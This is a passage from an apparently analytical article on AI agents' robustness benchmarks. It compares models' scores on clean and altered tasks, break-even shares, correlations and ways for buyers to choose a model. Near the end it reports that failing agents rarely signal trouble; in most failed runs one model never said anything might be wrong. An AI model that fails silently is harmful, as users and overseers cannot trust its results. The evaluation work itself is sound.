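(1 − *p*) × clean score + *p* × altered score

| Share of work like the altered tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-Sol |
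|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| 7% | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| 20% | 79.8 | 84.5 |
| 50% | 67.5 | 83.1 |

The two are equal at the break-even share:

break-even share = lead on clean tasks / (lead on clean tasks + the other model's lead on altered tasks)

DeepSeek-V4-Flash leads by 2.5 points on the clean tasks, while GPT-5.6-Sol leads by 33.6 points on the altered ones. The break-even share of altered tasks, at which the two models score equally overall, is therefore 2.5 / 36.1, or about 7%. GPT-5.6-Sol is the better choice for anyone who expects a larger share of altered tasks.

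Even the 7% is too favorable to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because 25 tasks are too few to establish a 2.5-point lead in clean accuracy. Each task is worth 4 points, so the lead is less than one task. *Position* calls a ranking fragile if removing up to a fifth of the datasets behind it would reverse the order. By analogy, this ranking is fragile, because removing one task that DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved and GPT-5.6-Sol failed would reverse it.

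The standard error of the lead would be 9.6 points if the two models' results on each task were unrelated. It is probably smaller because some tasks are hard for both models. With a standard error of 9.6 points, the 95% interval for the lead runs from −16 to +21 points. A lead of 21 points would put the break-even share at 39%, and a negative lead would mean that GPT-5.6-Sol wins on both scores.

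Its lead on the altered tasks is much better supported. Counting the 12 versions of each task as a single observation gives the 33.6-point lead a standard error of at most about 13 points. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, although a scoring problem could.

The calculation also gives the 12 perturbations equal weight. A buyer whose tool descriptions are accurate but whose staff write careless requests should use only the scores from the perturbations that alter requests.

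### Whether robustness follows from capability

Much of this testing would be unnecessary if better models were reliably more robust. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging film reviews to graduate-level science, under 24 combinations of harmless changes. Performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. The paper concludes that robustness appears once models master a task, and suggests that researchers put less emphasis on measuring it separately.

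The 92.4% comes from pooling the six datasets. Average performance ranges from 45% on the science questions to 97% on the film reviews, and about 87% of the variation in the 54 performance scores is between datasets rather than between models on the same dataset. So the result mostly shows that models answer easy questions more consistently than hard ones. That supports the paper's claim about mastering tasks, but it is little help in choosing between two models for one task. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b performed within a point of each other, but gpt-oss-120b gave the same answer under all 24 conditions on 78% of questions and gpt-oss-20b on 56%.

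The robustness measure also favors accurate models, because a model that gets every answer right gives the same answer every time. The paper allows for this by comparing each model with a random baseline, in which the model has the same chance of success on every question. On the film reviews, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of questions, against 33% to 54% for the baseline. But real questions differ in difficulty. A model that always solves the same 97 questions and always fails the other three would easily beat the baseline, which would show only that its errors fall on the same questions each time.

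Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate model would leave nothing to measure, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They also compared robustness across GAIA's three difficulty levels and found no systematic relationship. Many of the agents were close to the maximum robustness score, so a modest trend would have been hard to see. They do report that robustness generally improves with model size.

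Xu and colleagues compared relative drops with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. More capable models tended to lose a smaller share of their score, but the link was weak. The rank correlation, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon. With ten models, it would have to reach about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, but their relative drops on APEX-Agents are 4.4% and 46.6%, respectively.

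### Accurate agents that lose more

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, found cases where the more accurate model loses more. They turned 620 science and mathematics problems into conversations of 3 to 13 steps and introduced 13 kinds of perturbation, such as a false premise or a figure that contradicts an earlier step. Eight models attempted each condition three times. The results for three of them with a false premise were as follows:

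| | Clean | With a false premise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 96.4% | 65.4% | 31.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.8% | 73.5% | 21.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1% | 72.2% | 16.9 points |

GPT-5.6 is the most accurate model, but its accuracy falls the most when the problems change. Claude Opus 5's accuracy falls the least, though GPT-5.5 is more accurate than Claude Opus 5 on the original problems and slightly more accurate on the changed ones. Claude Opus 5 also graded the answers. Lyu and colleagues reduced the risk of bias by hiding which model had produced each answer and by accepting an answer only if human graders agreed.

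Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, similarly report that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that models with reasoning switched on were generally less robust. They tested 24 models, mostly from 2025, with noise added to users' messages and to the output of software tools, and found an average loss of 20.8%. Their scores for reasoning are more mixed. On τ²-bench, a customer-service test, eight models appear both with and without reasoning. When the tools were noisy, six of the eight lost a smaller share of their score with reasoning on. Search questions showed no clear pattern.

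### Do the measures explain the disagreement?

Applying several measures to the same runs is one way to find out. The table gives the rank correlation, calculated from the published results, between models' clean scores and three measures of robustness. A positive value means that models with higher clean scores tended to do better on that measure. The last column uses the perturbation in which a figure contradicts an earlier step.

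| Measure | APEX-Agents (10 models) | Toolathlon (10 models) | Scientific tasks (8 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on altered tasks | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Relative drop | −0.13 | 0.77 | −0.21 |
| Drop in points | −0.13 | 0.15 | −0.57 |

The choice of measure explains a good part of the disagreement. On all three sets of tasks, models with higher clean scores tended to have higher altered scores, but they had little or no advantage in points lost. In the same Toolathlon runs, clean score is strongly linked to the relative drop but hardly at all to the drop in points. Every model lost roughly 4 to 9 points, and dividing a similar loss by a smaller clean score makes the weaker model look more fragile.

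These correlations are rough, and only the two high values for Toolathlon clearly exceed what chance could produce. Chance also pushes the last two rows downward, because a lucky clean run raises both the clean score and the apparent drop. On APEX-Agents, the lack of a link depends on two models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without them, the correlation with the relative drop is 0.72. Excluding models after seeing the results proves nothing, but both have questionable scores. Kimi-K3's clean score of 40.0 is 28 points below that of its predecessor, Kimi-K2.6, although Kimi-K3 is far ahead on the general capability index.

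The size of the drop also depends on the kind of perturbation. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* used only light changes that preserve meaning, and it excludes tool use from its conclusions. In the scientific tasks, replacing technical terms with equivalent ones lowered scores by an average of 5 points, while inserting a figure that contradicted an earlier step lowered them by 51. In one example, an agent correctly calculated an error contribution of 10π/3, but then used the 20π/3 given in a worksheet and got the wrong total. Skill at the task therefore offers limited protection, because an agent that can do the calculation may still fail to question a document.

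For light edits, the clean score is a reasonable first guide to which model will do better on the edited problems. Golsefid's four models kept the same order of accuracy through the first four levels of severity, although single edits in *Brittlebench* often reordered closely matched models. For missing or false information, the altered score has to come from a test in the environment where the model will be used. A better experiment on the general question would give the same models the same edits, analyze each benchmark separately and report all three measures.

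### Choosing when the future mix is unknown

If one model scores higher than the others on both clean and altered problems, a buyer can choose it without knowing the mix of the two. On Toolathlon, GPT-5.6-Sol has the highest score on both, so it is the natural choice for any mix, although its lead over Claude Opus 5 is less than the value of one task.

When each of two models leads on one measure, the buyer only has to judge whether the work will fall above or below the break-even share. That share is 16% for GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on the scientific tasks. A laboratory that checks its premises carefully could reasonably choose GPT-5.6, while one that gives an agent unreviewed notes might prefer GPT-5.5.

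A buyer who doesn't know what share of their work will resemble the altered tasks can compare the largest possible loss from each choice. For work like APEX-Agents, GPT-5.6-Sol would score at most 2.5 points below DeepSeek-V4-Flash, if none of the work resembles the altered tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash could score 33.6 points below GPT-5.6-Sol, if all of it does. Choosing the option with the smallest maximum loss is called minimax regret, and here that option is clearly GPT-5.6-Sol. It is still the safer choice if the share is certain to stay below 20%, because the largest possible losses are then 2.5 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 4.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

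The rule treats every failure as equally serious, but failures that nobody notices do more harm, and agents rarely point them out. In 27 of the 30 failed runs that Xu and colleagues read, DeepSeek-V4-Flash never said that anything might be wrong. In the scientific tasks, 83% of the errors that spread beyond the step where they began were still present at the end. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without human review, since an agent that unpredictably fails one task in ten may be a useful assistant but is not fit to work alone. They also suggest minimum scores that a model must reach before it goes into use. For example, a buyer could first reject any model that scores below 60% on any likely condition, then compare the averages of the rest.

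Shifts can also make successful runs more expensive. On the altered tasks, Hunyuan-3-High used an average of 73% more tokens (the units of text providers usually charge for) per successful run. The typical run cost about the same, but a few very long runs raised the average, so a budget based on the clean test could be too low.

The buyer can estimate the mix once the model is in use. Suppose the buyer reads a random sample of 200 requests from the first month and finds that 30 of them, or 15%, have missing, irrelevant or false information like that in the altered tasks. The 95% interval for the true share is about 10% to 20%, which is entirely above the 7% break-even point. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests regularly, because tools, documents and databases change.
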